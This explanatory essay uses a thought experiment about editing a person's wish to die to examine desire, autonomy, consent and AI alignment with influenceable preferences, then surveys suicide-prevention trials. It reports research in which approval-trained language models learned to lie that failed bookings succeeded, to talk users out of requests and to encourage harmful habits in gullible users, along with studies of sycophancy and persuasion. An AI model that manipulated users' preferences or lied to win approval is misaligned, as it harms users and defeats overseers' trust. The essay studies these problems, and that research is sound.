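# Editing a Person's Desires So That They No Longer Wish to Die

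## The case of a removed wish to die

The removed wish to die is a thought experiment in moral philosophy. A person wants to die, and an agent with power over minds changes them so that they no longer want to, rather than letting them die or keeping them alive against their will. Afterwards, they sincerely say that they want to live. The question is whether the agent has wronged or cured them.

In the simplest version of the case, Mara is 400 years old, healthy and well informed about her situation, and she has wanted her life to end for twenty years. A controller is anyone, human or artificial, who can directly alter another person's mind and prevent that person's death. One night, a controller removes Mara's wish to die without asking her. In the morning she says, truthfully, that she is glad to be alive. Editing a mind this precisely is speculative, though Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in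 *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, expect advanced neurological technology to allow fairly fine-grained control of human motivation, with or without the subject's consent.

Mara's age and health rule out some easy answers. She isn't dying of anything, nobody has misled her, and twenty years is too long for a passing crisis. (Readers of Bernard Williams may suspect that by 400 she has run out of categorical desires, the commitments that, as Philosophy Now's *Who Wants to Live Forever* explains, give someone a reason to stay alive at all.)

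The controller could have let Mara die. She would then have got what she wanted, and her mind would have stayed as it was until the end. Some defenders of longer lives would not find that odd. *The Moral Case For Life Extension Research* (Current Affairs, 2017) presents the goal as letting people choose how long they live, and its author guesses that they would want several thousand years, not eternity. Many people would still balk. An essay from the University of Colorado Boulder (2026) traces much of the unease about physician-assisted suicide to a background assumption that nobody should choose when they die.

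It could also have kept Mara alive by force. She would still have wanted to die, and she could have kept saying so. In Gizmodo's *Why you should fight for your right to die*, a supporter of radical life extension calls compulsory endless life potentially dystopian.

The controller could instead have argued with Mara. She might have changed her mind, or she might have won the argument, and a controller that argues in good faith has to accept that risk. The edit avoids the risk, and Mara lives and wants to live, but she had no part in the change.

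### Preventing, persuading and editing

A belief is true when it matches the world, whereas a desire is more like a command, which someone fulfils by changing the world to match it. Philosophers call this difference "direction of fit", though they have not agreed on exactly what the comparison amounts to, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009). The distinction still helps explain what the controller did. Mara's desire did not match the world. Letting her die would have changed the world to match the desire, and preventing her death would have left the mismatch in place. The edit changes the desire to match a world in which Mara goes on living.

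Persuasion could also leave Mara wanting to live, so persuading and editing must differ in how they change her desires. An edit acts on the workings of the mind instead of giving the person reasons. Douglas (2024), in *An Intuitive, Abductive Argument for a Right against Mental Interference*, illustrates the difference with a belief that rain is coming. Someone who gives you that belief by electrically stimulating the relevant circuits in your brain has interfered with your mind, while someone who does it by pointing at dark clouds has only influenced it. Douglas then offers a deliberately narrow test, which is enough to establish interference when one person alters another's mental state by purely physical means, with no mental process among them. It remains unclear whether deception, threats, framing and suggestion count as interference, but the controller's work on a sleeping Mara clearly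 meets the test.

Other formulations are broader. Douglas's later book, as the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New open access book 'Protecting Minds'* (2026) summarises it, defends a right against significant mental changes caused by processes that are insensitive to the reasons for or against the change. Subliminal imagery and some kinds of conditioning, including loot boxes in computer games, can infringe that right. Ratoff (2024), in *The Right to Mental Autonomy*, goes further and holds that the only fully permissible ways to influence someone's thinking are those that try to engage their rational faculties. On either view, a controller could make the same edit slowly, without touching Mara's brain, by surrounding her for a year with cheerful images too brief to notice. Persuasion by argument can also come close to editing. Bostrom and Shulman think that powerful AIs might find humans easy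 to persuade, and an argument that Mara would accept whatever its merits hardly gives her reasons.

The closest example in this literature is much milder than Mara's case. Douglas imagines a housemate, Lucien, who has become a little gloomy and won't see a counsellor. While he sleeps, you put electrodes on his head and run a small current through the mood centres of his brain, which lifts his spirits for a week and has no other effects. Douglas thinks you wrong Lucien. Part of the wrong is that you gave him no chance to refuse. That can't be all of it, because complimenting a stranger's outfit also alters his mental states without permission, and it wrongs nobody. Douglas proposes a right against mental interference to account for the rest.

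By Douglas's criteria, the controller infringes Mara's right, because the intervention is plainly not trivial and she never waived the right. But Douglas defines the right as a *pro tanto* duty, which weightier considerations can override. No life was at stake in Lucien's case, whereas Mara's may be, and that could outweigh the duty. Philosophers also dispute whether we need such a right. Aas, in *In defence of mental integrity*, replies to Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby and Peter Ubel, who object that familiar rights and wrongs are already sufficient and that the new right would forbid too much, since we have no general duty to leave other people's minds alone. If Blumenthal-Barby and Ubel are correct, anyone who thinks the controller wronged Mara will have to explain the wrong in older terms, such as consent.

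### What there is to edit

Removing a wish can take more than one change, because a desire has several parts. On the most widely held theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. Rival theories identify desire with a disposition to take pleasure in the thing, or with the thing's appearing good. These usually occur together, but a controller with precise enough tools could separate them. If it removed only the disposition to act, Mara would still think of death as the best thing that could happen to her, but she would never do anything about it. Few people would call that a recovery. In the base case, Mara is glad, so the controller must have changed her feelings too, and perhaps her judgment.

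A preference, unlike a plain desire, is for one thing over another. Mara may prefer death to another century like the last one but have no view about a very different century. An adaptive preference is one a person has because of which options are open to them, as with the fox in the fable who calls the grapes he can't reach sour. In *Sour Grapes*, Elster (2016) asks why such preferences should guide social choice when the shortage of options produced them.

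It also matters whether the wish to die is intrinsic or instrumental. An intrinsic desire is for something wanted at least partly for its own sake, and an instrumental desire is for a means to something else. Many wishes to die are presumably instrumental. The person wants the pain or the tedium to stop and sees no other way to stop it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on desire describes instrumental desires as products of reasoning. A rational person who wants an end, and sees that something would bring it about, comes to want that thing too, automatically and without noticing. Suppose the controller deletes Mara's wish to die but leaves the tedium, her longing to be rid of it, and her belief that only death would end it. She should then reason her way back to the wish. For the edit to last, the controller has to change what the wish depends on or interfere with how she reasons.

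Mara's wish might have a different structure, though. The same entry describes "realizer" desires, where the thing wanted is an instance of the end and not a means to it, as holding one's tongue is an instance of being civil. Mara might want her life to have a finished shape, and think that finishing it consists in dying now. To remove the wish, a controller would then have to change her idea of a good life, because there would be no underlying misery to treat.

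People also have desires about their desires, which Harry Frankfurt made central to the philosophy of action in 1971. Lecture notes from Pomona College set out his terms. A first-order desire is a desire to do something. A second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire or, more loosely, any desire about one's desires, such as wanting not to want to die. A second-order volition is wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. Frankfurt's unwilling addict craves the drug but wishes the craving had no power over him, and he can say with some justification that a force other than his own moves him to take it.

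Mara might be in that position, hating her wish to die and longing to be free of it. But the base case more naturally describes someone who has lived with the wish for two decades and endorses it. If the controller changed only her first-order desire, she would wake up wanting to live and wishing she didn't want to. Since she wakes up glad, the controller presumably changed her higher-order desires too. This raises a standard worry about Frankfurt's theory, which lecture notes from MIT illustrate with hypnosis. If someone implants a second-order desire in you, bringing your other desires into line with it hardly makes you free. Appealing to a third-order desire doesn't help, because someone could implant that too.

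### Autonomy and consent

Autonomy is self-government, which means living by desires and judgments that are in the relevant sense one's own. Philosophers agree that brainwashing destroys autonomy but disagree about why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) sorts their answers into four overlapping families, which have sharply different implications for Mara's case.

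Coherentists hold that a person governs herself when her motives fit the point of view from which she judges them. On the strict version of the theory, it doesn't matter where that point of view came from, so Mara governed herself before the edit and still does after it, provided the controller left no conflict between her motives and her point of view. On a second family of theories, her motives must respond to a wide enough range of reasons. Mara meets this condition if she can still recognise a life that has become unbearable and want out of it, but not if the controller has made her love life regardless of the evidence. Other theorists ask whether she can evaluate her motives in light of everything else she believes and wants, and then revise them. They tend to say that someone whose practical reasoning others have directly manipulated no longer governs herself. Incompatibilists hold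 that no one governs motives that outside causes fully determine. They think the controller only makes this problem more vivid, since it would apply equally to desires Mara owed entirely to her upbringing.

The discussion so far concerns whether Mara governs herself before or after the edit. Whether the controller was entitled to act that night is a question of consent. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* says that a competent adult can, by consenting, permit what would otherwise violate her rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* gives the usual conditions in medicine: the person can make the decision, has received and understood the relevant information, and agrees voluntarily. Without such consent from a capable adult, doctors may not intervene substantially in her body or private sphere, even to help her, unless others are in serious danger. Mara was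 capable, no one else was at risk, and she had not consented.

The base case leaves open whether she would have refused to be changed, though this is easy to miss. She had refused for twenty years to want more life, but nobody had asked her about being changed. A person can want to die and also be willing to have the wish removed, while another person might find the offer appalling.

Medical ethics includes cases similar to the overnight edit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on consent describes a magic wand that treats an unwilling patient's ailments without breaking the skin, and asks whether an account of consent based on personal integrity would condemn its use. It also considers future patients who refuse a treatment that reliable algorithms predict they will be glad to have had. Mara's controller can be more certain than any algorithm that she will be glad, because the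 treatment itself produces the gladness. Her approval in the morning is retrospective endorsement, which is approval that comes after the intervention. If the controller had first made her agreeable and then asked, it would have obtained engineered consent, which is agreement that someone produces by shaping the desires of the person who agrees. Bostrom and Shulman worry about engineered consent in artificial minds.

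### What can vary

The case assumes that Mara is healthy. If she had a depressive illness, the controller would look more like a doctor. If she were in a wretched situation that the controller could improve, we would want to know why it changed her instead of her situation. Her wish might also come from long reflection while her life was going tolerably well. She might use the same words about wanting to die in each of these cases.

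The controller might delete only Mara's wish to die, cure the misery or boredom behind it and let the wish fade, or overturn her judgment that her life is complete. If it treats the boredom, she could in principle consider her restored interest in things and decide that she still wants to die, but she can't do that if it overturns her judgment.

Suppose next that Mara asked for the edit. Douglas discusses a doctor who restrains and sedates a delirious patient. The patient agreed to this beforehand, while fully competent, so he has probably waived the right that would otherwise protect him. Mara might have left similar instructions to change her if a wish to die ever lasted more than a year. Even advance consent may not be well informed, because some experiences alter a person's values so deeply that she cannot grasp beforehand what they will do to her. Philosophers call these experiences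 transformative and disagree about how well informed anyone's consent to them can be.

What Mara is glad about depends on whether the controller tells her about the edit. If she doesn't know, she will think her new appetite for life arose by itself or that she achieved it. If she knows, she can form an opinion of what the controller did, though she will be judging it with a mind the controller has changed.

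The same problem affects whether the edit can be undone. The controller may have kept a perfect record of the old Mara and be able to restore her in a minute, but the new Mara has no wish to go back. Bostrom and Shulman point out that some motivational changes make the changed person unwilling to reverse them. One safeguard they suggest for digital minds is to let an earlier saved state of the mind observe the effects of a modification and then approve or veto it. It is hard to guess whether the old Mara, who wanted to die, would approve the edit after watching a recording of the new Mara, who is glad to be alive.

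Finally, someone benefits from the edit, whether Mara, the friends who would have grieved for her, or the controller. Bostrom and Shulman's examples of harmful modification include pressure from employers and families, and governments that instil loyalty by force. But motives can be mixed, and a controller that gains from the edit may still do Mara good.

### Silencing a refusal or relieving a condition

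On one description of what happened to Mara, she had considered her life for twenty years and decided not to go on living. The controller could have respected that decision, or overruled it openly and put up with her protests. Instead it altered her, and the protests stopped because the person who had made them no longer existed.

On the other description, the controller removed something that had made life seem worthless to Mara. She can now see what she couldn't see before, much as people can when a long depression lifts, and she is glad, as we would expect of someone who has recovered. People don't usually find it sinister when patients stop complaining after a treatment has worked.

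Both descriptions fit everything that happened that night, including what Mara said in the morning. They differ on whether her wish to die was her judgment of her life or a condition that distorted that judgment.

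## Why a controller would change the wish instead of granting or refusing it

A controller that tries to satisfy people's preferences, under a rule that nobody may die, could edit Mara's desires without bearing her any ill will. The rule forbids it from granting her wish. Keeping her alive by force, or trying and failing to change her mind by argument, would leave her as dissatisfied as before. Editing her desires obeys the rule and leaves her satisfied by the morning.

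Richard Holton states the general problem in his preface to the 2016 edition of *Sour Grapes*. If satisfying desires is all that matters, then changing a desire to fit the world should be just as good as changing the world to fit the desire. Holton allows that sometimes it may be. A Stoic or a Buddhist who wants desires that fit the world, and works to have them, seems perfectly rational. The fox is different, because a blind mechanism changed his desire without his knowing. Holton also gives Elster's two objections to the utilitarian theory that it is right to satisfy people's desires. The first is that the fox would have done better with the grapes, however well he copes without them. The second is that if people's preferences adapt to anything, they will end up satisfied whatever we do, so the instruction to satisfy them gives us no guidance.

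Real people adapt only so far, but a controller with good enough tools could give Mara whatever preferences suit the life it has picked for her. It would then get a perfect score for almost any life, so it would have to choose between lives on some other basis, such as how much time each one takes to arrange. An edit takes one night, whereas giving a bored woman of 400 a life she finds worth living might take decades.

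### Three ways of keeping score

Whether the edit pays depends on which of Mara's preferences go into the score. Suppose the controller looks n years ahead and adds up a rating for each year. Write xₜ for what happens to Mara in year t. R₀ is the rating she would give as she was before the edit, Rₜ is the rating she gives in year t itself, and Rₙ is the rating she gives at the end, looking back. The controller could try to maximise any of three totals:

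- by her preferences before the edit: R₀(x₁) + R₀(x₂) + … + R₀(xₙ)
- by her preferences at each moment: R₁(x₁) + R₂(x₂) + … + Rₙ(xₙ)
- by her preferences after the edit: Rₙ(x₁) + Rₙ(x₂) + … + Rₙ(xₙ)

This example covers ten years and uses invented ratings. Before the edit, Mara gives −10 to a year of being alive and +10 to a year of being dead. Afterwards she gives +10 to a year of being alive. Suppose also that she would have objected to the edit, which the base case leaves open, and that her objection takes a further 20 off the total if her old preferences count on the night of the edit. If she dies, nobody is left to be satisfied or dissatisfied, so the moment-by-moment total is 0. The "after" total has to use the last preferences she had.

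| What the controller does | Preferences before the edit | Preferences at each moment | Preferences after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allows her to die | +100 | 0 | +100 |
| Refuses and keeps her alive | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| Edits the wish | −120 | +80 | +100 |

The rule against death removes the top row. By Mara's old preferences, refusing then ranks above editing, but only because she objects to the change. If she would have welcomed it, editing would rank higher. Editing ranks much higher by the other two standards.

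The rule against death matters less here than one might expect. On the moment-by-moment standard, editing Mara's desires scores best even if the controller is free to let her die, since the dead register no satisfaction. On the "after" standard, letting her die and editing her desires both get the full score of +100, so the controller needs some other reason to choose between them. This tie is a small instance of the limiting argument in Holton's preface.

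The exact numbers also don't matter much, because Mara's objection to the edit counts for less the longer she can expect to live. On the moment-by-moment standard, refusing scores −10n over n years and editing scores 10n − 20, so the two tie over one year and editing scores higher over any longer period. For refusal to win over ten years, her objection would have to subtract more than 200 points. Over another 400 years, it would have to subtract more than 8,000.

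### The general model

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out the general version of this arithmetic. It starts with a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent making a series of choices. The model consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another, and a reward function that the agent tries to maximise. The paper then adds a set of "cognitive states" that the person might be in. A cognitive state includes anything that affects how someone evaluates what happens, such as beliefs, emotions and preferences. Each has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can move the person from one cognitive state to another. The paper calls the problem normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

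Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, who never wants a system to show him conspiracy theories. If it does, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and always wants to see them. Bob rates the first exposure at −100 and each later one at +100. A system that maximises his ratings as they come in will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for cases where a person has two possible sets of preferences and can't return from the second to the first. If the person's average rating after the change would be higher than any policy could achieve without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always make the change.

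Bob's case looks like plain corruption, but Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence could seem welcome in a different story with the same mathematical structure. They conclude that the structure alone may not settle which preferences ought to count. Mara's table has the same limitation, since it would look the same whether the controller had cured a depression or suppressed a considered judgment.

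Developers already use something close to each of the three standards. A recommender system that maximises clicks roughly follows the user's preferences at each moment. Chatbot training in which people compare finished answers is closer to the "after" standard, because people judge the answers after being affected by them. Carroll and colleagues think this training is the more permissive of the two, since it doesn't count what the person thought beforehand. Learning once what someone wants, and then optimising for that, resembles the standard of preferences before the edit.

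### Systems that learn from approval

Simulations have produced the same pattern. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), an earlier paper led by Micah Carroll, compared an ordinary recommender with one that was penalised for shifting its simulated users' preferences. In one set of runs, the ordinary recommender scored 7.49 when judged by the preferences it had induced and −0.08 when judged by the users' initial preferences. The penalised recommender scored 5.28 and 6.21 on the same two measures.

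The closest parallel to Mara's controller in this literature is a booking assistant. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to get a thumbs-up from simulated users. In one of their four settings, the user asks for a booking, such as a flight, and the booking tool fails without the user seeing it. Users tended to mark the assistant down if it admitted the error, so it learned to lie that the booking had gone through. It also learned to respond to a wish it couldn't grant by trying to change the user's wish, for example by asking whether they were sure they wanted to go to New York in such weather. When the researchers used another model to filter problematic conversations out of the training data, the assistant stopped lying and discouraged users from traveling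 instead, which is harder to catch.

Such a system doesn't need many pliable users. In a setting that resembled therapy, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the simulated users gullible, meaning they would reward the model for encouraging habits like substance abuse. The model learned to recognise these users and encourage their habits, while still giving everyone else sensible advice. The users were also language models, so the experiments show what training on approval can teach, but not how often real people would go along with such encouragement.

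The evidence from real people is more mixed. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. They also ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Those who got the flattering version were about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to make amends than those who got the other version. Across the experiments, people trusted the flattering models more and were more inclined to use them again, so a developer who chose by approval would have kept the version that distorted users' judgment.

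Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found the same preference for agreement but no sign that agreeable systems changed more minds. They had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as a ban on single-use plastics, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. People rated the version that put accuracy first as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. The versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions, though the accuracy-first version was more likely than the unmodified model to leave people less confident. Perhaps people hold a view about plastics more firmly than their own account of a quarrel. Flattery may also win approval without changing either the world or the person's opinions. Mara's controller can't use that method, because she would still want to die even if it warmly agreed that her life was over.

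Approval is a particularly poor guide once the change has happened. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated method to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users seemed to have taken on false beliefs. Conversations in which users had acted on Claude's words against their own values got a much lower share than average, and many included expressions of regret. These users could still compare the result with what they valued, whereas users who now believed something false had no reason to complain.

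Sharma and colleagues also tested whether training would make this worse. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used a standard preference model, the kind that stands in for human judgment during training, to select the best. This selection did not change the rate of disempowering answers much. That is a better result than the users' ratings suggested, but the model still did not reliably screen out such answers.

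All of this concerns beliefs, confidence and single decisions. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) comes closest to showing a new desire. It reports that relationship-seeking AI can create demand for future AI companionship. Such an AI appeals most in single interactions, which is also where developers usually collect users' preferences. None of these systems has removed a wish that someone had held for twenty years. Mara's controller has the same incentive as they do, but far better tools.

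### Attempts to close the loophole

One obvious fix is to hold the controller to Mara's preferences from before the edit. In the table this protects her, given that she objects to being changed, but it would also hold the controller to those preferences if she later changed her own mind. Suppose she had recovered by her own efforts the following spring. A controller still using her old ratings, and free to let her die, would go on counting +10 for every year she was dead, long after she had stopped wanting to die. Carroll and colleagues call this kind of problem lock-in. Their example is a therapy chatbot that learns what a user called Charlie wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and then encourages those patterns even though he would have come to question them.

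Holding an assistant to a person's old preferences doesn't reliably prevent it from influencing that person, either. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there even though he is miserable.

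A stricter repair forbids the controller to change preferences at all. Carroll and colleagues define a change as a departure from how a person's preferences would have developed if the AI had done nothing. Under this rule, the AI couldn't teach anyone to like opera or treat anyone's phobia. If Mara's wish would have lasted another twenty years, the controller would have to leave it alone even if she begged for help. The problem is worse when the rule against death also applies, because Mara might die if the controller did nothing, and then she would have no later preferences for it to preserve.

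A penalty is less strict than a prohibition, and a controller will accept it when the gain is large enough. The penalised recommender lost 2.21 points judged by the preferences it induced and gained 6.29 judged by the preferences users started with, which looks worthwhile. In Mara's case, by the moment-by-moment standard, editing her would remain the best option under any penalty below 180 points. Shortening the controller's horizon has a similar weakness. It discourages slow influence, but Carroll and colleagues show that it can encourage quick influence, such as clickbait that users soon regret.

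Carroll and colleagues' own proposal requires something like unanimity. The AI may influence a person only if every version of that person who could result would rate the outcome at least as highly as the outcome of doing nothing. If doing nothing means letting Mara die, the old Mara vetoes the edit. If it means keeping her alive with her wish intact, the edit fails by exactly the 20 points of her objection, and it would have passed if she had been willing to be changed. It seems right that the result should depend on her willingness, which the controller never asked her about. Carroll and colleagues admit a drawback, which is that different versions of a person often disagree, and then inaction may be the only policy that passes.

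In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) ask developers to govern how preferences change rather than look for the right fixed preferences. They note that we already accept some deliberate shaping of preferences, as in moral education and public health campaigns against smoking. They think a person's values should develop coherently and on good evidence, in ways that the person endorses on reflection and that leave them empowered and safe from manipulation. This standard would allow therapy and rule out subliminal tricks. It may not stop Mara's controller, because an agent that can edit a person's wish can also edit the reflection that leads them to endorse the change.

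The remaining option is to require the controller to ask first. A controller that may edit Mara only with her prior agreement can't present her with a finished change in the morning, but it has a reason to get her to agree. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI systems in laboratory studies are often at least as good as non-expert humans at changing people's minds, and recent research suggests that people find them more persuasive after longer and more personal contact. Mara could be in daily contact with her controller for centuries, and how much her agreement would mean after that is a separate question.

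*Friendship Is Optimal*, a fan fiction story by Iceman, is an extreme example of this. According to TV Tropes, a games company builds an AI whose only drive is to satisfy everybody's values "through friendship and ponies", which it promises to do with their full consent. It wants people to upload themselves into its virtual world. Commenters there note that the AI asks again after every refusal and that a yes said in anger counts. Others add that it understands people well enough to arrange events so that almost anyone would agree.

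### Meaning well and wanting a yes

The controller that edited Mara's desires may care how her life goes and treat her satisfaction as evidence of that, or it may want her recorded as satisfied because that scores well or keeps her from complaining. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls the second case "preference laundering", in which a system appears to serve a user's wishes while shaping them to suit its own ends.

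We can't tell from Mara's gladness which controller she had. In the base case her gladness is real, but a controller that cared only about appearances might well have made her really glad too, because real gladness is the most dependable way to produce convincing consent.

The controller's explanation may not help much more. Williams and colleagues let some of their models reason in private before answering. When these models went on to encourage harmful behaviour, they almost always justified it by the user's well-being, even in scenarios the researchers had designed to make that justification as difficult as possible. The researchers caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrived at its answer. Instructing a system to be honest may not be enough either. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated audiences and found that a 6.3%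 rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation. The models behaved this way even when explicitly told to stay truthful.

The more useful cases are those where Mara's approval doesn't match what is good for her. A controller that wanted only her approval would be content to make her say she was glad without making her feel it. It would have no reason to relieve her boredom unless the boredom was going to show, and it would prefer that she not find out about the edit if that might upset her. A controller that meant well might still edit her, and might be badly mistaken in doing so, but it would want to know how she was getting on even when nobody was measuring her approval.

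It would also treat people the same whether or not they were easy to please. Williams and colleagues tested a trained model on pairs of users who differed only in character. The model encouraged the gullible user and gave the independent one proper advice. If a controller quietly edited people who were sure to be grateful, but argued patiently with people who would find out and object, that would be good evidence that it wanted their approval.

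## How a wish to die is removed today, and what trials have measured

No treatment can yet remove a patient's wish to die directly. Doctors and therapists relieve it by changing something it seems to depend on: the person's circumstances, beliefs about the future, mood, or sense that life has a point. Ketamine can act within an hour, while talking therapy takes weeks. Much of the research measured something other than the wish. Several of the largest trials counted suicide attempts and hospital admissions, but a person can stop attempting suicide while wanting to die as much as before.

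### Scoring a wish to die

These trials usually use the Scale for Suicide Ideation, which the psychiatrist Aaron Beck and his colleagues published in 1979. According to National Elf Service's *Ketamine and suicidal ideation*, it has 19 items, each scored 0, 1 or 2, for a maximum score of 38. An interviewer asks how much the person wants to live, how much they want to die, whether their reasons for living outweigh their reasons for dying, how long the suicidal thoughts last, what holds them back from suicide and whether they have made plans. Patients can also fill in a questionnaire version with the same range of scores.

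A low total score can hide a strong wish to die. A French ketamine trial counted anyone scoring 3 or less as being in remission, so a patient could score the maximum of 2 for wanting to die and almost nothing on the other items, and still count as a success. The threshold also varies between trials. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Site aiTBS for Suicidal Ideation in Adolescents With Major Depressive Disorder*, set it at 8. A patient scoring 6 would have been in remission in their trial but ill enough to enter the French one, which admitted anyone who scored above 3.

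One item asks about the person's attitude to the wish, which is close to Frankfurt's idea of second-order desires. Rejecting the wish scores 0 and accepting it scores 2, so someone who hates her wish to die scores lower than Mara, who endorses hers. This makes clinical sense, since people who accept the wish are presumably in more danger. But acceptance, which raises the severity score, is also what a philosopher might take as evidence that the wish is really Mara's own. She would score 10 before any questions about plans, with full marks for having no wish to live, a strong wish to die, stronger reasons for dying than for living, constant thoughts of dying, and acceptance of those thoughts.

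### Changing the circumstances

If someone wants to die because they are in pain, destitute or alone, the obvious remedy is to change that. Researchers can hardly withhold pain relief to see whether a wish to die persists, but they have studied the effects of money and company. *Income Shocks and Suicides* (Christian, Hensel and Roth, 2019) examined a cash transfer programme for poor households in Indonesia, which reduced suicides by about 0.36 per 100,000 people a year, or 18%. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Postcrisis Suicide Prevention* (Motto and Bostrom, 2001) followed 843 people who had left hospital after a depressive or suicidal crisis and refused further care. Half of them received short, friendly letters at least four times a year for five years. Fewer people in that half died by suicide, and the difference was significant for the first two years. Both studies counted deaths,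 so they don't show how many people stopped wanting to die.

In Belgium, some psychiatric patients chose to go on living after doctors agreed to their requests for euthanasia. *Euthanasia requests, procedures and outcomes for 100 Belgian patients* (Thienpont et al., 2015) reviewed the files of 100 consecutive psychiatric patients who had asked for euthanasia between 2007 and 2011. Their average age was 47, 77 were women, and the most common diagnoses were depression and personality disorder. Doctors accepted 48 of the requests and carried out 35. Of the other 13 patients whose requests they had accepted, eight postponed or cancelled because having the option gave them enough peace of mind to continue living.

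Eight people is a small sample, and a review of files has no comparison group. We also don't know that these patients stopped wanting to die, since a person can be calm enough to go on living and still hope to stop one day. The process did not calm everyone, as six of the 100 had died by suicide by the end of 2012. Still, nobody had directly altered the eight patients' desires or argued them out of anything. They were granted what they had asked for and had not yet needed to use it.

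A controller that isn't allowed to let anyone die can't make Mara that offer, so it can't find out whether the offer would have been enough. Belgian doctors couldn't make it either, because Mara is healthy. According to *Trends in assisted dying among patients with psychiatric disorders and dementia*, Belgian law requires a serious and incurable condition and constant, unbearable suffering that nobody can relieve.

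### Changing beliefs

Talking therapies work partly on what a person believes, especially the belief that nothing will get better. Katz, Rogers and colleagues (2021), in *Lithium Treatment in the Prevention of Repeat Suicide-Related Outcomes in Veterans*, list cognitive behavioural therapy, dialectical behaviour therapy and problem-solving therapy as effective against suicidal behaviour. In cognitive behavioural therapy, patient and therapist go over the thoughts that preceded a crisis, test them against the evidence and rehearse other ways of responding. This is much closer to persuasion than to editing, because the patient can disagree.

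*Cognitive Therapy for the Prevention of Suicide Attempts* (Brown, Ten Have and colleagues, 2005) reports a trial of ten sessions of cognitive therapy, involving 120 adults who had recently attempted suicide. Over the next eighteen months, 24.1% of the therapy group made another attempt, compared with 41.6% of those who received usual care. The therapy group was also less hopeless at six months, but the two groups did not differ significantly in suicidal thoughts at any point. The therapy seems to have changed what people did when they had suicidal thoughts much more than it changed the thoughts themselves, if it changed them at all.

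Some of these conversations now take place with AI systems, and their effect on suicidal thoughts is poorly measured. OpenAI (2025), in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations containing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Clinicians who compared answers for the company found that an updated GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesirable ones than the older GPT-4o, but this comparison did not measure the effect on users. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) found that people who used a purpose-built chatbot for four weeks had a larger fall in depression than those on a waiting list, though suicidal thoughts were not a main outcome. The most direct evidence of benefit comes from a weaker study, *Loneliness and suicide mitigation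 for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, in which Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika. Of these, 3% credited the app with stopping their suicidal thoughts. Families in the United States have sued OpenAI over suicides that followed long conversations with ChatGPT. Cheng and colleagues' finding that chatbots affirm people too readily suggests how such a conversation could go wrong, but their experiments were about quarrels.

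### Changing mood with drugs

Ketamine, an anaesthetic that doctors use at lower doses against depression, is the fastest of the drugs. In the French trial mentioned above, published in the *BMJ* in 2022, Abbar and colleagues recruited 156 adults who had admitted themselves to one of seven hospitals with suicidal thoughts. Each received two 40-minute infusions of either ketamine or salt water, a day apart, on top of their existing treatment. By the third day, 63% of the ketamine group were in remission, against 31.6% of the placebo group. Shaughnessy (2022) reports in *Ketamine Reduces Suicidal Ideation Quickly* that remission could begin within 40 minutes of the first dose, and calculates that doctors would need to treat about three patients to get one extra remission.

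At six weeks, 69.5% of the ketamine group and 56.3% of the placebo group were in remission. The gap had fallen from about 31 percentage points to 13 and was no longer statistically significant. It narrowed because remission rose in both groups, but more in the placebo group. On these figures, ketamine mostly brought forward a recovery that many of the patients would have made anyway, although many people dropped out of both groups, which makes the later figures less reliable. The trial's abstract nevertheless claimed persistent benefits, and *Psychedelics*, a review of safety and efficacy, addresses that claim in its discussion of misleading reporting.

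The early result also varied by diagnosis. Among patients with bipolar disorder, 84.6% of those on ketamine were in remission at day three, against 28% on placebo. Among those with depression, the figures were 42.3% and 35.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Many patients could also have guessed whether they were getting ketamine or the saline placebo, since ketamine makes some people feel sedated or detached from themselves. For this reason, more recent trials often use midazolam, a sedative, as the placebo. Despite the early relief, there was no clear fall in suicide attempts. Over the six weeks, six people in the ketamine group and eight in the placebo group attempted suicide, and one person in the ketamine group died. According to the National Elf Service, these events occurred in people whom the drug had helped little.

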